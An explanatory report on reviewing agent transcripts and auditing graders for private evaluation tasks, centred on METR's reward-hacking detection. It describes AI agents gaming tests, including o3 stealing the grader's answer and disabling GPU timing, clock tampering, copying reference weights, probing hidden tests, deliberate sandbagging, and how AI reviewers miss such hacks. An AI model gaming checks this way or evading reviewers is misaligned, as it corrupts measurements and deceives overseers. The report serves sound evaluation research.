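# Transcript review and grader auditing in organizations that keep their agent tasks private

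## Scores, graders and private tasks

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test agents by setting them tasks, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice server, and reporting the share that they complete. A program usually decides whether an attempt succeeded, because people could not judge thousands of attempts one by one. These programs make mistakes. Anyone who uses public tasks can report the mistakes they notice, but when an organization keeps its tasks private, its staff have to find the mistakes themselves. They do this mostly by reading records of what the agents did, increasingly with help from language models.

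Whether this in-house reading can do the job of outside complaints depends first on what can go wrong between a task and its score.

### One task, from instructions to grade

Suppose a billing program rounds each line of an invoice to the cent before adding the lines up, so long invoices come out a few cents wrong. An evaluator turns this bug into a task. The agent gets a copy of the code on an isolated Linux machine, a command line, and written instructions to repair the invoice total, not to consult later versions of the program, and to write a script that prints the corrected total of each of the six invoices in the data folder. The evaluator also writes a grader, the program that scores the attempt. It runs six tests on the repaired function, one per invoice, then runs the agent's script and compares the printed totals with a list of correct ones. The score is 1 if everything matches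 and 0 otherwise.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In a good run, the agent lists the files, opens the function, reproduces the error on one invoice, moves the rounding to the end, writes the script and submits. The transcript is the full record of the run: the instructions, the model's messages and visible reasoning, and every command with its output. The grader does not read it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. This is sensible advice,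 but it means that a score of 1 gives no information about how the agent got there.

In another run, the agent opens the test files in the same folder and finds six invoices with their expected totals. It adds a lookup table to the function so that each of those invoices returns its expected total. The tests pass, the script prints the right totals, and the grader gives the run a 1, but a seventh invoice would still get the wrong total. This is a false pass, a passing grade for a run that did not solve the intended task by permitted means.

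A third agent searches the program's version history, where it finds the maintainers' fix for the bug because the evaluator forgot to delete the later part. The agent copies the fix, and the function now works for any invoice. This is also a false pass, because the agent broke the rule about later versions and the evaluator has learned only that the agent can search and copy.

If the instructions had not forbidden copying, the same run would be harder to classify. It would still be an unintended solution, which is any route to a passing score that the designers did not mean to allow. NIST's *Background*, a page on cheating in evaluations that the US standards agency published in November 2025, classifies such cases by the evaluator's intent. The measurement has failed whether or not the model broke a rule or should have known better, which are separate questions about the model.

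Graders can also fail correct work. A fourth agent repairs the function properly and saves its script as `totals.py`. The grader looks for `report.py`, a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, and gives a 0. This is a false failure, meaning that the work was right or that the run failed only because the task or its set-up was broken. Anthropic reports the same fault with file paths from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, and describes a grader on another benchmark that rejected "96.12" because it expected 96.124991…. False failures can be visible in the scores, whereas a false pass looks like any other pass. According to the guide, when the strongest models never pass a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

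### Two sources of false passes

Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, divide cheating in evaluations into two kinds, and found both in CAISI's own logs. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer, as the third agent did in the version history. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, as the second agent did with its table of totals. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, suggest sorting cases by whether the agent's action changed what it knows about the answer or what the scorer does with an answer already fixed. Real cases can involve both, as when the second agent had to read the expected totals before it could hard-code them.

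The second and third agents require different repairs. Deleting the later history stops only the third, and testing on a hidden seventh invoice stops only the second. The third agent's copied code would pass any test, so no improvement to an outcome grader will catch that run, but a reviewer can find the evidence in the transcript.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader pair of conditions that also covers false failures. Outcome validity means that a positive grade indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the skill in question. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent pass without the skill, or when an impossible task makes an agent fail despite having it. An agent can also pass falsely without cheating. The customer-service benchmark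 τ-bench deliberately includes some impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket, which the agent should recognize and refuse. Zhu and colleagues submitted an agent that returned nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, beating an agent built on GPT-4o.

### Why organizations keep tasks private

Organizations usually keep tasks private to prevent them from leaking into training data. Developers train models on text from the web, and a model that has read a task together with its solution can pass from memory. METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has released only a small part of its HCAST suite. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the public part, reports that the full suite has 189 tasks in 78 families, and that 11 of the families are public. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*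 describes METR's privacy labels, which reflect the same concern. One label marks tasks that only METR has seen and used, another marks tasks that are online without their solutions, and another marks those online with solutions.

Angulo and colleagues count five routes by which the answer can reach a model, and keeping the test set private closes only one of them, exposure to the item itself. Even if the invoice task stayed secret, a model might know the bug from the public repository where the evaluator found it. It might also know of a later event that settled the answer, or have seen so many rounding bugs that it recognizes the solution from the pattern. The fifth route is finding the answer during the run, which can happen whatever the model saw in training. Because this depends on what one agent did on one occasion, Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators must check for it in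 the transcript of each run. Private tasks therefore still need review, and the main effect of privacy is to exclude people who would otherwise have helped with it.

A second reason to keep tasks private is that some contain hazardous content. A task that tests whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack, or help with a chemical weapon, is partly a set of instructions for doing so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works on both dangers. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), whose title uses the institute's earlier name, says that UK AISI keeps its methods confidential because of the risk of manipulation if they became known. The institute also restricts publication where results touch proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Elsewhere, UK AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods.

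A company that has paid experts to write tasks, or built them from its own code, also has a commercial reason not to share them with competitors. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists closed sets for internal or industry-specific use as a separate category, alongside intermediate arrangements such as publishing the questions without the answers. For agent tasks, such an arrangement is only a partial remedy, because an outsider who could read the invoice instructions but not the grader would have no way of knowing that the grader looks for `report.py`.

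Keeping tasks private makes their errors harder to correct. When a result on an open benchmark looks wrong, users can open the task and find out why. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, discovered this way that agents were reading about later fixes in the version history, and users have corrected other open benchmarks too. Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten popular open-source benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. Private tasks probably have similar faults, but outsiders can't inspect them. There are technical schemes for auditing a benchmark while keeping it secret, but *TRUCE* (2024), which proposes one, acknowledges that such audits may fail to identify a benchmark's problems.

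### What grading errors do to a pass rate

Let $s$ be the true success rate, the share of runs that solve the task by permitted means. Let $a$ be the share of true failures that the grader passes, and $b$ the share of true successes that it fails. The observed pass rate is

$$q = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) give equivalent equations for language-model graders. The equation holds for any grader that returns a pass or a fail.

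In 1,000 runs with $s = 0.30$, $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, the grader passes 270 of the 300 true successes and 35 of the 700 true failures. The score is $q = 0.305$, very close to the true rate of 0.30, even though the grader got 65 runs (6.5%) wrong by failing 30 successes and passing 35 failures. The two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel. Lee and colleagues show that they cancel completely at only one true success rate, $a/(a+b)$, which here is one third. The score is too high below that rate and too low above it. With the same grader, a model that truly succeeds 5% of the time scores 9.25%, and one that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 73%.

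Suppose a second model is no more able than the first but cheats more, so that $a$ rises to 0.15. The 270 correct passes stay the same, the false passes rise from 35 to 105, and $q$ becomes 0.375. The second model scores seven points higher on a leaderboard only because it exploits the same grader's loopholes more often. NIST observes that an evaluation with loopholes in effect penalizes models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

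Can one correct the score afterwards? Solving the equation for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

which statisticians know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and which duly recovers 0.30 from 0.305. But somebody has to estimate $a$ and $b$ by checking a sample of grades by hand, and the estimates may not carry over from one model to the next. Apply the first model's $a = 0.05$ to the second model and the "corrected" rate is 0.382, further from the truth than the raw score. Fiedler found worse on real data. On one subject of the MMLU-Pro question set, a comparison that shared one set of error rates between two models gave a confidently negative difference where the true difference was positive. Those were language models judging exam answers, not graders of agent tasks, but the arithmetic is the same.

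### How many transcripts to read

Checking grades by hand means reading many transcripts. UK AISI analysed 6,390 from one study of its private cybersecurity tasks, many of them longer than 10,000 words. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide whose authors include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection and suggests sampling.

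Suppose that in 1% of runs the agent hacks the reward, meaning it gets a high score by exploiting the grader or the set-up instead of doing the task. A reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts then has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of seeing no hacks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would need to read 299 transcripts. At 10,000 words each, that is about three million words, which partly explains the interest in AI reviewers.

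The same calculation, run in reverse, limits how common hacking could be when a reviewer finds none. If the reviewer reads $n$ random transcripts and finds no hack, the 95% upper bound on the share of hacked runs is about $3/n$. Fifty clean transcripts are compatible with a rate of 6%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 300. A statement that reviewers found no cheating means little unless it includes how many transcripts they read and how they chose them.

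Reviewers can reduce the number of transcripts they read in two ways. The first is to skip the failures, since successful hacks are recorded as passes. In the example with 305 passes per 1,000 runs, 10 hacked runs make up 3.3% of the passes, and reading 90 random passes is enough for a 95% chance of finding one. However, a reviewer who reads only passes will never see a false failure. The second is to pick the runs most likely to contain faults. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a token limit, and models that solve the harder tasks while failing the easier ones. This should turn up more faults per hour of reading, but it gives no bound on how common they are, because the sample is no longer random. UK AISI listed this among the limitations of its own review, and wanted a future protocol to include a sampling procedure that gives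 such a bound.

These figures assume a reader who recognizes every hack. If the reader catches a share $r$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(rn)$. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of transaction agents in commercial use, an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The study put the judge's recall at about 0.2, counting patterns of defects rather than individual cases. At that recall, 300 clean transcripts would be evidence of a rate below 5%, rather than below 1%. Even a perfect reader can find only what the transcript contains. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents under test broke out of their isolated environment, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

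## METR: finding reward hacking in its task runs

METR has published its review procedure, several thousand labelled transcripts, and a comparison of two ways of detecting reward hacking. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens.

METR draws its tasks from three suites, which it describes in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. HCAST, which is mostly private, covers cybersecurity, AI research, general reasoning and software engineering. RE-Bench contains advanced AI research problems that require experiments and efficient use of computing power to score well. SWAA contains short software tasks that help measure models from before 2023. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to an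 agent's results. The curve gives the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, so false passes on long tasks raise the estimate.

### From a thousand runs to a final score

METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates as it measures new models. Staff first arrange access to the model. For an open-source model, they need a host that retains no data, because otherwise the private tasks would stay on another company's servers. They then try the model on a small development set and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its loop of actions and results. They also fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model.

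The measurement uses a separate test set, with six independent runs per task and about 1,000 runs in total. The runs could finish in a day, but staff often have to restart because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. When the runs are done, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and look for reward hacks. Language models and keyword searches flag some runs, and people flag others. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide which grades to change before the results are analyzed. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

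So reviewers mostly read runs that were already flagged. METR gives no figure there for the unflagged runs they also read. Without one, an outsider can't put an upper bound on the share of hacks that went undetected.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran an AI reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 385 HCAST and RE-Bench runs, and the reviewer flagged 27. People read those 27 and confirmed 14 as reward hacks. Staff re-scored the 14 as failures, which lowered the model's time horizon. Staff change a grade only when the cheating is unambiguous and has made the attempt look successful.

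Nearly half of the 27 flags were false alarms, which is tolerable with so few to read. Missed hacks are harder to count. The same AI reviewer had caught 95% of a collection of known hacks by other models. If it did equally well here, there were about 15 hacks in total, and METR missed at most one beyond the 14 it confirmed. But the collection contains only hacks that somebody had already found, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may not cheat in the same ways as earlier models.

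### The o3 study of June 2025

METR developed this procedure from a cruder one. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, concentrates on o3, a model that OpenAI had released that April. METR had tested its tasks on people and agents beforehand to make the tasks robust to cheating. The people could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. Testing with people was evidently a poor way to find the loopholes that o3 would use.

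On RE-Bench, staff looked for abnormally high scores and read those runs. After finding hacks among the top scores in three task families, they read every o3 run in those families. They found far more hacks this way, because many attempts had failed and had not produced high scores. A failed hack does not distort the pass rate, but it shows what the model tries to do.

High scores don't help detect cheating on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1. METR instead told an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to read the transcript, point to the steps where the agent seemed to cheat, and estimate how likely it was that the agent had cheated on purpose. With the steps identified, a human checker doesn't have to search the whole transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) similarly asks for the numbers of the commands that carry out the hack. Both of METR's methods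 raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to pick out runs for people to read.

METR found hacks in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and warned that it might have missed some. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times higher, or about 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually hacked in every run. A single rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of tasks behind it. The Decoder reported a rate of about 1–2% of test cases from METR's pre-release tests of o3. The HCAST and RE-Bench counts come from a version of o3 slightly earlier than the public one, which behaved similarly.

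METR suggests that o3 reward hacked much more often on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have primed the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks were perhaps also harder, and the scaffold was different. Part of the gap may also come from how METR searched for reward hacking. Staff read every run in the worst RE-Bench task families, but on HCAST they read only the runs the AI reviewer had flagged, so the HCAST figure probably omits more cases.

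In one of the published hacks, o3 had to write a fast program that computes a running total over a list of numbers on a graphics processor (GPU). The grader computed the correct answer itself, then ran and timed o3's program and compared the results. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched through the functions running at the time, found the answer the grader had just computed, and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes a program wait for the GPU to finish, so the grader could not measure the real running time. The output was correct and seemed to have taken almost no time.

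To recognize this from the code alone, a reader would have to know that a Python function can read the variables of the code that called it. The reader would also have to know that a GPU works in the background, so a timer that doesn't wait for it measures very little. Finally, the reader would have to know that the grader computes its answer first, or the search wouldn't make sense as a hack. In this run, the hack was easy to recognize because o3 described the shortcut in a note at the top of the function. Other hacks in the study were just as open. In one, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with the right answer came out true.

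### What two methods together still miss

METR compared its two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an earlier Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Together, the methods found five hacks. Both found two of them, the AI reviewer alone found another two, and the score check alone found one. METR concluded that its totals might be significant underestimates. It added that the AI reviewer was crude and that staff had barely refined its instructions.

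METR did not estimate how many hacks had escaped both methods, but its counts allow a rough calculation, the one ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. Here the AI reviewer's four hacks are the marked fish. The score check found two of those four, which suggests that it finds about half of all hacks. Since it found three altogether, there should be about six:

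$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each method found and $m$ is the number that both found. On this estimate, only one hack escaped.

The formula assumes that the two methods are independent, so that a hack the AI reviewer has caught is no more likely than any other to turn up in the score check. This is doubtful, because a blatant hack tends to produce an absurd score and also to leave an open explanation in the transcript, so both methods will catch it. A hack that raises the score a little and that the agent never mentions may escape both. If both methods are good at the same obvious cases, the estimate is too low. For example, if the five hacks were all blatant and the same runs contained ten quiet ones that neither method caught, the formula would still give six, although the true number would be fifteen.

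The estimate also rests on very small numbers. If the totals had still been three and four but the overlap had been one hack instead of two, the estimate would have been twelve.

### MALT, a collection with known answers

Measuring an AI reviewer properly requires many transcripts that people have already labeled. METR had none, so it built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which it released in October 2025. METR collected 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. Contractors and METR employees reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and judged 1,014 benign. The other 1,676 showed behavior that could spoil an evaluation, such as reward hacking or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

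Most of those 1,676 transcripts are artificial. METR staff searched existing runs for sandbagging and found none, so they created 1,505 transcripts by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and having another model delete mentions of the instruction from its reasoning. The reward hacks occurred without instruction, because telling models to hack did not work very well. METR found 103 examples, more than 40 of them from o3, through abnormal scores, some automated classification and searches for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "fast path". People then reviewed every one.

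Nobody checked the remaining 8,229 transcripts thoroughly. METR presumes they are benign but expects 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would mean about 490 transcripts have some problem, though not necessarily a hack. That is more than the total number of natural examples METR found by searching. METR therefore tested its AI reviewers only on the transcripts that people had read.

Each AI reviewer gave every transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best, GPT-5, had a 0.96 probability of scoring a randomly chosen reward hack higher than a randomly chosen benign run. A reviewer's practical value depends on how many hacks it catches without raising more false alarms than staff can check. METR estimates that its staff can handle false alarms on about 5% of runs during an evaluation. At that rate, the best AI reviewer caught 87% of the reward hacks.

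In 1,000 runs with 30 hacks, such a reviewer would flag about 26 of the hacks and 49 honest runs. People would read 75 transcripts instead of 1,000 and miss four hacks. The reviewer's recall would be much higher than the roughly 0.2 in *Catching One in Five*.

However, the 87% is a share of the hacks that METR found using abnormal scores, keywords and language models. If all of these methods miss some kind of hack, MALT contains few or no labelled examples of it, and an AI reviewer can miss it too with little or no effect on its score. METR acknowledges that the natural examples are few and lack diversity, and that the results may overstate how well AI reviewers would do against models that had learned to hide their intentions.

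AI reviewers also miss hacks that the agent does not hide. In one MALT transcript, the agent had to make a program faster, and it replaced the system clock with one that reported a thousandth of the real time. In a code comment, the agent described this as shrinking the time that the scorer would measure. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the AI reviewer, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with the timers. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the AI reviewers also failed to flag a few obvious hacks that staff found by other means. The keyword search is crude, but it is worth keeping because it misses different hacks.

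Hiding the model's private reasoning from the AI reviewers made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, though few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. METR explains that an attempted hack has to appear in what the agent does, usually in its code. Hiding the reasoning did make sandbagging harder to detect, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that is unable to do the task.

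### The transcripts METR kept back

METR released 7,179 of the transcripts, covering 169 tasks that were already public. It withheld the other 3,740 to keep the private tasks out of training data and to have a set in reserve, though it invites researchers who would benefit from the full collection to contact it. A transcript contains the task's instructions and often a working solution, so publishing it comes close to publishing the task. METR's reasons for keeping tasks private therefore also apply to their transcripts, which are the best evidence about its reviews of those tasks.

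Other researchers have used public MALT transcripts in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking. It puts hacking runs alongside reviewed benign ones, from the same task and model where possible. Anyone can read the public transcripts and dispute METR's labels, but the public must rely on METR's account of the withheld transcripts, which come from 234 tasks.

### A replication on a public task

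An outsider has reproduced one of METR's findings about o3. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published an account by a participant who spent a week on the project in December 2025. The task is publicly available and was one of the most hackable in RE-Bench. The agent gets a script that trains a language model and must make the script run faster. The result counts as valid if the trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are close enough to those of a reference model. An agent can therefore pass the check in very little time by copying the reference model instead of training one.

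The participant ran o3 on the task ten times and used GPT-5 to judge whether each run was honest. GPT-5 judged all ten to be hacks. Even with so few runs, this is strong evidence of a high hacking rate, since a model that hacked less than 74% of the time would produce ten hacks in a row less than 5% of the time.

Because the task was public, the participant could also test different instructions. Adding a sentence forbidding copying made no difference, which fits METR's finding that instructions not to cheat had almost no effect on o3. But adding the line "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" cut the hacks to three in ten. The participant called the effect brittle and could not explain it. Still, METR had reported no instruction that worked as well, and the participant, an outsider, found this one within a week.

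The replication is weaker as a check on METR's reviewing. GPT-5 made the judgments, with some spot checks by the participant, so a systematic mistake it shared with METR's AI reviewer could have gone undetected. The public version of the task may also differ slightly from the one METR used. More importantly, the participant tested the easiest claim to confirm, that a hack happens nearly every time. To check the 0.7% rate on HCAST, an outsider would need hundreds of runs on mostly private tasks, and would then have to agree with METR about which runs were hacks.

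### When people disagree, or cannot tell

That agreement is hard to reach. On a task that involved solving programming-contest problems in Rust, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were somewhere in the files and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but conceded that trying to read answers that do not exist may not be cheating. Another task allowed only a few operations from a programming library. Models often used forbidden ones and got very high scores because the grader often failed to detect them. METR could not tell whether the models were cheating or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its tally.

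A few months later, MALT treated ignoring a task's instructions as reward hacking, and METR gave the example of using a forbidden library. MALT also counts failed attempts, while METR's re-scoring covers only unambiguous hacks that produced a pass. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but the resulting rates measure different things. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks also disagree about whether to count a failed exploit, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned exploit.

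Human reviewers can agree well when the cases are clear. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed artificial transcripts, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rejected more of the samples in categories that call for judgment, including manipulation of running times, which is also how o3 hacked several of METR's tasks.

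METR expects this problem to grow, and warned in the June 2025 study that it might one day lose confidence in its manual review of flagged runs. Recognizing a hack is easy when the model explains its strategy. Otherwise, a reviewer may need to know the task well and read the code carefully, and sometimes needs enough expertise to tell a brittle trick from a clever optimization. In 2025 the models mostly did explain their strategies, both in their transcripts and in the private reasoning that OpenAI searched on METR's behalf. But METR feared that if developers penalized a model whenever an AI reviewer caught it hacking, they might accidentally teach it to hack in ways the reviewer couldn't detect. METR therefore said it would have to check more carefully if blatant hacks disappeared, and suggested that developers fix the exploited grader instead of penalizing the model.

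There are signs of the change that METR feared, though blatant hacks still occur. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes exploits as taking more steps, and more complex ones, than before. It also cites a finding that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, so more than a quarter did not. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or to appear to have completed them. Its examples of deception include erasing evidence and choosing methods that lower the risk of getting caught.

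In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Sol sometimes handed in intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. One such submission may look like ordinary work, so a reviewer would have to follow several of them, and know which tests were supposed to stay hidden, to see that the agent was extracting the answers.

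## METR: re-scored runs and broken tasks in published time horizons

METR's main published result is the 50% time horizon rather than a pass rate, and a few changed grades can shift it by hours.

### How grades become hours

The curve that METR fits for each agent gives the probability $p$ that the agent passes a task of length $t$, measured in skilled-human time:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

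The fitting procedure chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to make the agent's recorded passes and failures as probable as possible. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. METR explained the method in a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, along with one refinement that gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

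The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen. During 2025 the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, a range of two doublings. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on a forum, points out that METR had only 14 tasks in that range, or about seven per doubling. If the tasks are evenly spaced and the slope does not change, passing one more lengthens an agent's horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. The same task would add only 0.6 percentage points to a pass rate on the 170 tasks METR was using.

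The horizon is even less stable when it approaches the length of the suite's longest tasks. At the time of the March post, METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours. Once an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length where its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends on extending the curve past the data.

Correcting a false failure on a very short task can lower a model's time horizon. METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve assigns very short tasks a near-certain chance of success, so failing one carries a large penalty in the fit. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance and the model fails it, the natural logarithm of the probability is −6.9, compared with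 −0.7 for a failure at even odds. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so failures on short tasks flatten the fit. For a model near the end of the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so a broken five-minute task could raise the strongest model's horizon. Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial effect.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: four figures from one set of runs

In November 2025 METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR counted the 14 confirmed reward hacks as failures. If it had counted them as successes, the estimate would have been 3 hours 50 minutes.

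The rule of seven tasks per doubling accounts for a difference of this size. The 385 checked runs covered roughly 100 tasks, or about four runs per task, so 14 runs equal about three and a half tasks. That is half a doubling, the difference between 2 hours 42 minutes and about 3 hours 49 minutes. The close agreement with METR's own fit is partly luck, but changing under 4% of the checked grades was bound to have a large effect. The changes also lowered the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6.

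METR staff also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model to find out whether the model or the task was at fault. Some of the failures seemed genuine, but others came from tasks that were ambiguous or that assumed the agent could do something its set-up did not allow. The time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven problematic tasks, and to about 5 hours 15 minutes when it also counted the hacks as successes.

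| | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks count as failures | 2h42m (main result) | 3h28m |
| Hacks count as successes | 3h50m | 5h15m |

The main result is the lowest of the four because it includes the correction for hacks but not the one for faulty tasks, which METR reported only as a check. METR had a good reason to treat the two differently, because staff had investigated only failed runs when searching for faulty tasks, which METR called "a highly biased procedure."

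Reviewing only failed runs can bias a score. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks are broken, and that every agent fails five of them and passes the other five. An agent that solves 45 of the 90 sound tasks scores 50 out of 100, which happens to equal its true rate of 50% on the sound tasks. A reviewer who reads only failures finds the five impossible tasks and drops them. This raises the score to 50 out of 95, or 53%, which is less accurate even though all five dropped tasks were broken.

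METR examined passing runs, but it was looking for reward hacks. If an agent honestly submitted a wrong solution and a lenient grader accepted it, METR was not looking for that kind of mistake in either search. So the 3 hours 28 minutes figure is not simply a corrected version of the 2 hours 42 minutes figure.

The faulty tasks distorted the comparison between models less than they distorted each model's horizon. Leaving out the seven tasks also raised the earlier GPT-5's horizon by 28%, so the newer model's relative lead stayed the same. Scoring reward hacks leniently can distort the comparison, because a model that hacks more often gains more from it.

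The seven tasks also lowered the highest time horizon the suite could measure. METR estimated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matches, on each task, the best agent METR had tested. It was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks. METR warned that both figures are too high, because they use the luckiest agent's result on each task and may include hacks. Still, a few tasks that no agent can pass legitimately can hide a good deal of progress by the strongest agents.

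The choice among the four figures hardly mattered for METR's purpose, which was to find out whether OpenAI's models might pose catastrophic risks within the next six months. METR considered even 5 hours 15 minutes far from concerning. The choice matters more to people who use the horizons to track the speed of progress. The highest figure is almost double the lowest, and on METR's trends at the time, horizons took four to seven months to double.

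### GPT-5.6 Sol: when the rule decides the result

By June 2026 the same choice of rule largely determined the estimated time horizon. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI and detected so much cheating that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on the rule.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
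|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

When an agent cheats, nobody learns whether it could have done the task honestly. Each rule supplies an answer to that question. Suppose an agent tries a long task ten times and cheats in four of the runs. In the six honest runs it passes three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if the cheating runs count as failures, 3 out of 6 if the evaluator discards them, and 7 out of 10 if they count as successes. More generally, if $x$ is the share of runs that passed honestly, $c$ the share with cheating, and $u$ the unknown share of cheating runs that the agent would otherwise have passed, the rate wanted is

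$$s = x + cu$$

Counting cheating as failure sets $u = 0$. This makes sense as a rule of conduct, since the agent did not do the task as instructed, but it is probably too harsh as a measure of ability, because an agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. The resulting horizon still isn't a strict lower limit, since any cheating the reviewers missed counts as success.

Counting cheating as success sets $u = 1$, so it credits the agent with every task whose grader it fooled. This gave Sol a horizon at least nine times as long as the longest task in the suite. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

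Discarding the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have passed them at the same rate as the honest ones, so that $u = x/(1-c)$. This overestimates the pass rate if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck. If the agent cheats in every run of a task, no honest runs remain and the rule gives no estimate. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

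METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its tasks and runs, so they show how much the result might change with different tasks and runs, but not with a different scoring rule. The standard rule's interval ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. For Codex-Max, by contrast, counting the hacks as successes kept the estimate inside the published interval.

METR therefore did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure would have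 put it far ahead of both. The only direct way to learn what Sol could do without cheating would be to fix the exploited tasks and run them again, though an agent this inclined to cheat might find new loopholes.

### GPT-5.4 and later measurements

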